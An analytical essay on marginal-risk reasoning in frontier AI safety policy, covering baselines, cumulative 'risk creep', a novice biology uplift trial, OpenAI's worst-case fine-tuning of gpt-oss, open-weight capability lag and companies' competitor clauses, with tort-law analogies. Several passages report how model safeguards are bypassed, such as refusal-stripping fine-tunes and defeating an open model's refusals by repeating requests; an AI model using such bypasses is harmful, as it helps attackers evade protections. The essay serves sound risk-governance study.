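In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members also used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that existing tools, including other companies' leading models, did not. The same model could therefore count as a large increase in risk at one company and no increase at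 another. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some developers also compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model.

The Forum contrasts static standards, which a developer sets once and never adjusts, with assessments of how much a model adds to existing risk. It calls only these assessments "marginal", although a developer can also measure added risk against a fixed baseline. A static standard provides a clear and stable benchmark, while a moving one reflects new threats and tools.

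"The technology of 2023" could mean the world as it was in 2023 or today's world without AI. The difference matters because threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Forum points out. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment alone would have raised successful attacks from 1 a year in 2023 to 1.5 in 2026. Using the world of 2023 as the baseline would wrongly attribute that increase to AI. Today's world without AI is a better baseline for isolating AI's effect, but nobody can observe it. Researchers can approximate it only by giving some people today's internet and laboratory equipment while denying them AI.

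The right baseline depends on the decision. A company that wants to know what one release would change should use a post-AI baseline. A legislature that wants to know whether AI as a whole has made attacks more dangerous needs a pre-AI baseline, because a post-AI baseline includes any danger that earlier models have added.

### How small increases add up

Suppose developers release ten models one after another, each a little more helpful to attackers than the best one before it. Each adds 0.5 successful attacks a year.

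| Releases so far | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 6 |

With a tolerance of one extra success per release, each of the ten models passes when compared with the post-AI baseline at the time of its release, yet attackers end up succeeding three and a half times as often as before. A tolerance stated as a percentage can make this worse. If each release raised the number of successes by 25%, as the first one in the table does, ten releases would raise it from 2 to nearly 19.

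The Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. Each developer may be right that its contribution is small, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. This is most likely if developers report only their own additions and nobody is responsible for the total.

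A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can pass the test by taking smaller steps. If the tolerance is one extra success per release, a model that would add three fails. But the developer could release six successive versions that each add half a success, and every version would pass. The post mentions limiting the rate of increase instead. That would close the loophole, but a limit of one extra success a year would still allow ten in a decade.

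The post also argues that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. This holds only if the harms add together, and for misuse they often don't. An attacker who can use any of ten equally helpful models needs only one. If ten rivals released such models on the same day, each able to raise successes from 2 to 2.5, the total might rise only to 2.5. It would rise further if the models reached different attackers, or if attackers could achieve more by combining them. The table reaches 7 because each model improves on the one before, so the increases accumulate mainly because models become more capable, not because there are more of them.

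For the same reason, the post's main analogy is weaker than it looks. The post describes a biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and says that the existence of an equally careless laboratory would not excuse it. That is surely right, but a marginal assessment would lead to the same conclusion. Each laboratory can have its own accident, so this one still adds almost a full percentage point to the monthly risk. The analogy applies better to accidents caused by AI systems than to attackers choosing between models.

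### When a fixed baseline protects nobody

A fixed baseline prevents small increases in risk from being counted as part of the background risk. The Forum objects that such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards.

Suppose there was 1 successful attack a year before AI, and other companies' releases have already raised that to 5. A careful developer now has a model that would add none. A rule that allowed an increase of only 1 over the pre-AI baseline would forbid the release, because the total is already 4 above it. But if the developer complies, there will still be 5 successful attacks a year, and honest users will lose whatever benefits the model offered.

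This is a good objection to imposing a fixed baseline on one developer, but a much weaker objection to a rule that binds all developers. A regulator who had controlled every release in the table and allowed one success above the starting total of 2 would have approved two models and rejected the third, keeping the total at 3.

The baseline should therefore contain only what the decision-maker cannot change. For a company, that includes its rivals' existing models. For a government, it includes open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and perhaps models from abroad, but not the future releases of companies it regulates. How a company should treat its own earlier models is less clear, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves the question unresolved. A company should leave out of the baseline any of its models that it can still withdraw or restrict, because otherwise it could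 use one risky release to justify another.

Developers could instead report their results against both baselines. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. One could also cap total risk. With a cap of 4 successful attacks a year, the first four models in the table would pass and the fifth would fail, even though it adds no more risk than the others.

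Once someone had measured both figures, reporting them would take little extra work and would reveal the accumulation. A cap is harder to apply because it requires an estimate of absolute risk, which people adopted marginal risk partly to avoid. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that such estimates are still too rough to enforce a cap precisely. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise building a margin of safety into thresholds to allow for such errors. A regulator who could not accept more than 4 might therefore start refusing releases at 3.

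A cap is also unfair to later developers, because those who release first use up the allowance. An open-weight model could also take the total past the cap permanently. Blocking later models would prevent further increases but would not undo that one, so governments would have to reduce the harm in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals fix their software. Even so, a rough cap that leads to such preparations seems better than approving models one by one without looking at the total.

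### The control group decides what a trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give one group access to an AI model and compare its performance on a task with that of a control group. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 12% with last year's AI models and 13% with a new one. The new model's uplift is eight percentage points if the control group has only the internet, but one point if it has last year's models. Both figures would be correct, but reporting either without describing the control group would mislead readers.

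The result also depends on which version of the new model the test group uses. If researchers switch off the safeguards, they measure what the model can do rather than what attackers could get from the released version. Judging both the model and its safeguards would take four groups: one with the internet, one with existing AI models, one with the new model as released and one with the new model with its safeguards off. These groups correspond, in order, to the success rates of 1%, 2%, 2.5% and 10% in the worked example.

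*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols. All participants could use the internet, but AI models were blocked for one group. The other group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

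Few people in either group completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need about 340 people per group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

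Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Combining data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

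The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned ordinary novices into competent virologists. It also suggests that safeguards on those models had little novice laboratory work of this kind to prevent, since performance rose only modestly even with the classifiers off. It provides much less evidence about experienced biologists, or about a group with more time and money than students have over a summer. Because the control group was not supposed to use AI at all, the trial cannot show how much any one model added to what the others already offered.

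The trial also cannot show what later models would do. Some of the difficulties came from the AI systems of the time, which often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A more accurate model could remove these obstacles, but it might help less with manual skills, for which both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. The trial therefore neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's judgement about the biological capabilities of Fable 5, a much newer system.

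### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Attackers can strip the refusals from such models, so testing only the released versions would have shown little about the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the most dangerous version that an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing could produce. They trained the larger model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

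In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI answered no to two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The first question uses a set threshold, and the second uses a post-AI baseline.

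Wallace and colleagues found that the modified gpt-oss was less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below the High threshold. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model they tested in biology, but on most of those tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss without the extra training. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

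OpenAI did not give the competing open models the same additional training, so its worst-case comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. Erring in that direction is reasonable. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 is a closed model that OpenAI can monitor and withdraw. An equally capable open model can still add risk by making the same help permanently available.

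The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio, an outside group, did not test two of the competing models because they appeared after it had finished its analysis. Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for whoever came next. Asking both questions gave some protection against a long series of small increases, which would eventually have crossed the High threshold even if no single one looked significant.

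*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. It adds that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm an open model may cause later. It advises developers to test again after a material change, such as new training or new tools for the model to use.

### How quickly a post-AI baseline goes out of date

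When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, attackers gain access to similar capabilities without effective safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that recent open models performed about as well at cyberattacks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

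On the institute's 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also ran longer exercises in simulated computer networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute gives the longer exercises less weight because it has fewer of them. It made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The models' safeguards hardly interfered, and repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past them.

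A gap this short can quickly overturn a judgement about marginal risk. In the worked example, the new model would lead to 10 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 2.5 with them. Suppose an open-weight model with the same capability appears four to seven months later. The post-AI baseline then rises from 2 to 10, and the safeguarded model's marginal risk falls to zero, although the world has become far more dangerous. Before the open model appeared, the safeguards would have prevented 2.5 to 4.4 successful attacks. Afterwards, they would protect people only from attackers who could not or did not switch to the open model.

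The value of the safeguards depends partly on what defenders do with those months. If they use the best closed models to fix their software in time, attackers using the open model will find fewer flaws to exploit, and the baseline will rise, but not as far as 10.

Any claim about marginal risk against a post-AI baseline should therefore include a date, and in cybersecurity it may need checking again within half a year. But the time open models take to catch up with closed ones can vary. The institute cautioned that its results could not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump in closed models' capability in April 2026. The institute and its American counterpart later tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models in offensive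 cyber tasks.

The estimate also applies only to cyberattacks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on external data. Neither figure shows how soon an open model could offer the biological help that Anthropic believes only Fable 5 can provide.

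## Competitors' safeguards as the baseline

When attackers can get equally dangerous help from a less protected model, a developer may question whether to keep its own strict safeguards. Several safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Developers ordinarily use a post-AI baseline to decide whether to release a new model, but a competitor clause can also weaken protections that a developer has already promised.

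Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took account of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording of their frameworks differs a great deal, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

### What the frameworks allow

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, of April 2025. It applies when another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it

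- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI repeated most of these conditions when it announced the framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The clause may not last much longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework in *Path to Astra*, when it classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement between 7 October and 9 November.

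OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. This document has no competitor clause, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. That commitment may limit how far the company could go under the other framework, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

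Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A broader clause, added in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. The clause could therefore apply before the rival had released anything. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk itself. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

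Anthropic dropped this clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no clause permitting the company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level. Such a clause is less necessary now because Anthropic also dropped much of the commitment it qualified. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

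For known chemical and biological weapons, the new text is stricter than the old clause. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, including its classifiers, and makes no exception for cases where competitors' safeguards are weak. The policy makes no comparable promise about cyberattacks, because none of its four capability thresholds is specifically about them.

An appendix on competitors, added in Version 3.0, mostly does the opposite of the old clause. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic must match their protection and delay its own models until it does. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay until it can make such an argument itself or loses its lead. But "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, so a model's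 ability to help build a biological weapon does not by itself trigger either promise.

Anthropic can still cite its rivals to justify going ahead. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on its small share of that risk, it must report how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

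Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says the company may adjust its recommended levels of security against theft of a model's parameters if the model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than lowering safeguards against misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

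Competitors matter at an earlier stage in Meta's February 2025 framework, because a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's model may fall below the threshold, in which case Meta would not need to invoke an exception. By contrast, a rival's release cannot change whether a model counts as dangerous under a fixed baseline. OpenAI's legal framework defines meaningful help to novices with biological weapons relative to the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for help with novel weapons.

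| Framework | What a rival's model can affect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, more protection than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | The safeguards required | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The case for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | A reported comparison, plus approval by the board and trust if it plays a major role |
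| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security against theft | Capabilities not meaningfully different from those of public models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model counts as critical | The scenario would occur without Meta's model |

Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company using such a clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to acknowledge any use publicly, and it required stronger safeguards for Astra. The lack of announcements is weaker evidence about Meta, which could consider a rival's model when applying its threshold and never announce an exception.

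### The argument for matching a weaker rival

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies whose frameworks explicitly justify their clauses. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The rival's model can give attackers the same dangerous help.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
3. Attackers whom the developer's safeguards would stop will use the rival's model instead.
4. Therefore the developer's stricter safeguards prevent little harm.
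5. Strict safeguards cost money and block honest users, so the developer may lower them.

If the first three premises are true, this is a reasonable argument. Keeping a classifier that blocks thousands of honest biologists makes little sense if every attacker it stops goes elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that the idea is intuitively appealing, but they doubt that a company could show that the premises are true. It would have to determine that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. No framework explains how to do this.

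The first step is hard because companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company knows less about a rival's model, and the rival's published results may come from different tests or overstate what the model can do.

OpenAI sometimes treats one of its own models as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, which leads to stronger safeguards. Making the same assumption about a rival's model would have the opposite effect, because OpenAI would be weakening its own safeguards in response to a danger that might not exist. A competitor clause therefore needs positive evidence that the rival's model is dangerous, and OpenAI is right to require rigorous confirmation.

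The second step is hard because a rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, and others, such as training data filtering, may not show in the model's behavior. Companies also lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, so they can hardly tell whether a rival's are equivalent.

This step has become somewhat easier since Williams and colleagues wrote. FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026 found many universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others, a gap that is hard to attribute to measurement error. Weak safeguards also make the first step easier, because a developer that can jailbreak a rival's model can test its capabilities. But such a test does not show how quickly the rival notices misuse and bans the people responsible, which may matter more than the initial refusal.

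### Would attackers switch?

Even if the first two premises are true, the third may be false. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse. Attackers must know that the rival's model would help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

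Many attackers have never heard of the most permissive model, and they may use a famous chatbot because they already have an account with it. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving to an open-weight model can require powerful computers and some technical skill. Open-weight models support the argument because nobody can withdraw them, so their help will remain available, but they also weaken it because some attackers will find them too difficult to run.

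In the worked example, 2.5% of the 100 would-be attackers succeed with the developer's safeguarded model. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and 4% of the attackers who use it succeed. Only 40 of the 100 know about the rival's model and can switch to it. The developer then lowers its own safeguards to match, so that 4% of the attackers who use its model succeed too.

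| | Attackers using the rival's model | Attackers using the developer's model | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 0 | 100 at 2.5% | 2.5 |
| After it, with the developer's safeguards unchanged | 40 at 4% | 60 at 2.5% | 3.1 |
| After the developer matches the rival | 40 at 4% | 60 at 4% | 4.0 |

The developer's claim that it adds no risk is false, because matching the rival's safeguards leads to 0.9 more successful attacks a year. This is more than the 0.6 added by the rival's release, because the developer weakened the protection against every attacker who had stayed, while the rival reached only those who switched.

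More generally, if s of the 100 attackers would use the rival's model, and the developer raises the success rate with its own model from q to r, it adds (100 − s) × (r − q) successes. The claim of no added risk is exactly true only if every attacker would switch, but it is nearly true if almost all would. With 95 switching, matching the rival would add only 0.075 successes a year. The developer therefore needs to estimate s, and testing either model won't provide that estimate. Studying which models criminals discuss and use might help, but the attackers who worry the developer most may leave few traces.

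The third condition can fail even if everyone switches. Suppose all 100 attackers already use the rival's model, and 4 succeed. Suppose also that the developer's model is better at planning an attack and the rival's is better at writing code. If an attacker with unrestricted help from both has a 5% chance of success, lowering the developer's safeguards would raise the number of successful attackers from 4 to 5.

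These conditions concern deliberate misuse. The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, because the people harmed weren't seeking a harmful model. If two companies each expose a million users to the same fault, about twice as many people are at risk as when only one company does.

### A race to the bottom

A competitor clause can also lower standards across the industry even if every company assesses the risk accurately. Williams and colleagues warn that it lets the least responsible developer set the baseline for everyone else. If one company skips a costly safeguard, several others could lower theirs at about the same time to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Standards could also decline gradually, as small increases in risk add up.

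They contrast this with a principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This principle also compares a system with what others have built, but it prevents standards from falling. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

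The airline comparison leaves out the best argument for the clause, which is that an attacker can avoid a well-protected AI model by choosing another. Passengers who board a safer airline are better protected whatever its competitors do. But as the worked case shows, this difference matters only to the extent that attackers switch.

Anthropic is also concerned about the developers with the weakest protections, but draws a different conclusion. It argues that if a responsible company paused while others carried on without strong protections, those developers would set the pace and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is separate from the one about attackers switching models, and it could justify continuing to compete even if the company's own release added some harm. But it justifies weakening a particular safeguard only if keeping that safeguard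 would leave the company unable to compete. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff, so stricter safeguards don't always put a company at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival somewhat reduces the risk of a race to the bottom. If two companies both follow this rule and can measure each other's safeguards accurately, they cannot both lower their standards in response to each other, because only one of them can be the more protective. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards, both may think the rule allows them to lower their own. Companies have an incentive to make this mistake, because concluding that a rival is careless lets them spend less on safeguards.

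The condition does not stop a company from following a rival that has no such rule. A developer can also meet it by being only trivially more protective than its rival. If the developer in the worked case lowered its safeguards until 3.9% of attackers succeeded with its model, it would still meet the condition, since the rival's figure is 4%. The expected total would be 3.94 successes, so the condition would prevent only 0.06 of the 0.9 extra successes.

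The main constraint is therefore the other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI's clause does not define a meaningful increase. If the limit is one extra success a year, as assumed earlier, the developer could match the rival completely, since this adds only 0.9. If the rival applied the same limit to its own release, which adds 0.6, that would pass too, and the total would rise by 1.5 without either company exceeding its limit.

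OpenAI could make the clause much safer by stating in advance how large an increase it would accept and counting the rival's contribution towards it. With a joint limit of one extra success above the original 2.5, the rival's 0.6 would leave room for 0.4. The developer could then let the success rate on its own model rise from 2.5% up to about 3.2%. OpenAI should also commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model, which the clause does not require. These numbers would be rough, because absolute risk is hard to estimate, but a company that cannot estimate them even roughly cannot show that it has met its own condition.

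A narrower response would often do less harm. If a rival's model freely explains one technique, the developer could stop blocking questions about that technique and keep its other safeguards. Honest users would benefit, and attackers would get only help they could easily find elsewhere. Anthropic's appendix also includes the reverse of a competitor clause. If a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it. This promise covers all its models but does not necessarily require Anthropic to delay a release.

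### Does a rival's recklessness excuse anyone?

David Krueger, the AI researcher who drew the analogy with two careless biology laboratories, rejects this use of marginal risk altogether. He thinks "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but not for putting other people's lives at risk. He also argues that companies should coordinate to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks, and that making marginal risk a normal part of policy undermines that coordination.

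His argument applies to AI systems that escape human control as well as to misuse. He reasoned that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

One participant in the discussion replied that Krueger had misunderstood why people work at these companies. In this view, they believe they improve the odds of a good future, which is different from believing they add little to the danger. Krueger answered that he was criticising how institutions use the concept to justify taking risks, not individuals' motives. His answer seems fair for the written policies. Anthropic's 2024 clause relied on its own contribution being small, and its current policy still allows that argument alongside others.

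Another reply corrected Krueger's arithmetic with a simplified example. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and it has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The probability of catastrophe with n developers is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

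Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his simpler calculation is more accurate when the risks are smaller. But the corrected example may support his broader case better. Each of the three developers can truthfully report that, given the other two, it adds only 2.88 points. Those figures sum to less than 9 points, but the developers together create a risk of over 89, so their marginal assessments leave out most of the danger.

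The same thing can happen with misuse. Suppose two companies each offer a model that 4% of attackers can misuse successfully, and all 100 attackers know about both models and can switch freely. If one company tightens its safeguards to 2.5%, the attackers use the other model and 4 still succeed. If both tighten, only 2.5 succeed. Each company can correctly claim that its own weak safeguards make no difference, yet 1.5 more attackers succeed than if both had tightened them.

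Krueger is therefore right that marginal risk is a poor standard for the industry as a whole. A regulator who can bind both companies should not accept the excuse from either. His argument is less persuasive against a single company that has tried to get its rivals to agree and failed. If every attacker would switch to a rival's model, keeping strict safeguards would burden the company's honest users and protect nobody, unless its example helped to persuade others or gave a regulator a standard to impose. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses faults that several AI companies share and remarks that "reality does not grade on a curve". He is right that total harm does not shrink because everyone contributes to it, but how much one company can reduce that harm depends on what the others do.

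### When several companies contribute to one harm

The same difficulty arises after an attack, when a court has to decide who caused it. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the "but-for" test). If the attacker could have used any of several companies' models, each company can argue that he would have succeeded without its model, and a court applying the test could clear them all.

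Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, because the other four mines would still have made him ill. Some jurisdictions still hold all five operators liable for failing to protect him. They abandon the but-for test in such cases because it would excuse everyone who contributed.

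The analogy is closest when an attacker uses several companies' models for the same attack, and weaker when he uses only one. All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but a company whose model the attacker never used did not contribute to his attack. The company whose model he used can still argue that he would have used another company's model instead, and it is less clear how a court would treat that argument. Williams and colleagues offer the asbestos case only as an indication that liability is a real risk, not as a full legal analysis.

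A company that lowers existing safeguards may be in a worse legal position than one that never had them. By introducing them it acknowledged the danger, so it would be hard for it to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. This public notice is one of the clause's best features, because it lets outsiders challenge the company's reasoning, but it could also provide evidence for a future claimant, which gives companies an incentive to avoid it. A company that takes account of its rivals when it sets its threshold, as Meta's framework allows, might leave much less evidence.

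## Industry custom, reasonable care and the best that can be done

Competitors' weak safeguards matter because attackers may switch models, but people also judge whether a company has been careful enough by comparing it with its competitors. A developer accused of carelessness may answer that it followed existing practice. This could mean that it did what firms usually do, what a reasonable firm would do, or the most a firm can practicably do. Courts and regulators distinguished these standards long before AI, in cases about tugs, barges and coal mines.

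### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for ports further north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale struck the next day off Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs on the same route had stopped at the breakwater, and three of their captains testified that they had received weather forecasts by radio. The radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* were the captains' own and did not work properly.

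No statute required tugs like these to carry a radio. But one captain testified that 90% of the tugs on the coast had one, and in *The T.J. Hooper* the trial judge, Coxe (1931), concluded that the practice was almost universal. He held the tugs' owner liable for not following it.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand reached the same result on appeal for a different reason. He found that only one company equipped its tugs with radios, while the rest left that to their crews. But he did not think this excused the owner, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and crews could use them to learn of dangers they had no other way to discover.

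Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not. He thought a court could then simply say that the companies with radios were right. He also remarked that even a universal practice may be too lax, but he did not need that point to decide the case. People often overstate the case by citing it as one in which a court found a whole industry negligent.

The two judges disagreed about the custom because Coxe counted the radios on board and Hand counted the owners who supplied them. Whether AI developers share a custom also depends on which practice is counted. The leading developers all train their models to refuse harmful requests, but only two of the four developers in FAR.AI's comparison have safeguards that withstand known jailbreaks. On Hand's reasoning, neither of the other two could defend itself by pointing out that the other also lacks such safeguards.

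The barges were also in poor condition, and Hand held the tugs liable even though he thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse poor monitoring by saying that a DNA seller should have turned the attacker away.

### What custom can show about AI safeguards

Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. When many firms have done the same work for decades, their habits reflect what went wrong before. Their customers may also have insisted on precautions. A barge owner, for example, can refuse to hire a tug without a radio.

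Custom among AI developers is much weaker evidence of reasonable care. It is only a few years old, and there has been no AI-assisted epidemic from which developers could learn which precautions work. Most of the people such an epidemic would kill are not customers, so they cannot press for better safeguards by switching to another developer.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes emerging industry standards for red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), risk analysis and outside audits, which give other companies a baseline to follow. But only a few firms set the custom, which makes it vulnerable to a race to the bottom, a risk that GovAI's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* also warns about. If three of four leading developers use a safeguard and one of the three drops it, the practice falls from a clear majority to an even split. The company that dropped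 the safeguard could then cite that split as a defence.

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the reasoning about radios directly to AI. It argues that developers have a duty to act on safety logs and risk assessments because these are available to them. It also treats whether safeguards are brittle or robust as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care.

This seems right but incomplete, because attackers, unlike storms, adapt. A radio was just as useful after every tug had one, but if every developer adopts the same classifier, an attacker who learns to defeat it at one can defeat it at all of them. A newly published jailbreak can also make an unchanged safeguard inadequate. A custom of testing safeguards regularly and fixing them within days would therefore be better evidence of care than a custom of using any particular tool.

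### The Hand formula

Developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare explains, and this duty covers how they develop, store and release their systems. As professionals, they must meet the standard of a prudent expert, according to *Operational Agency*. Neither the duty nor this standard specifies how much care is reasonable.

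Hand offered a method fifteen years after the tug case, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted their lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

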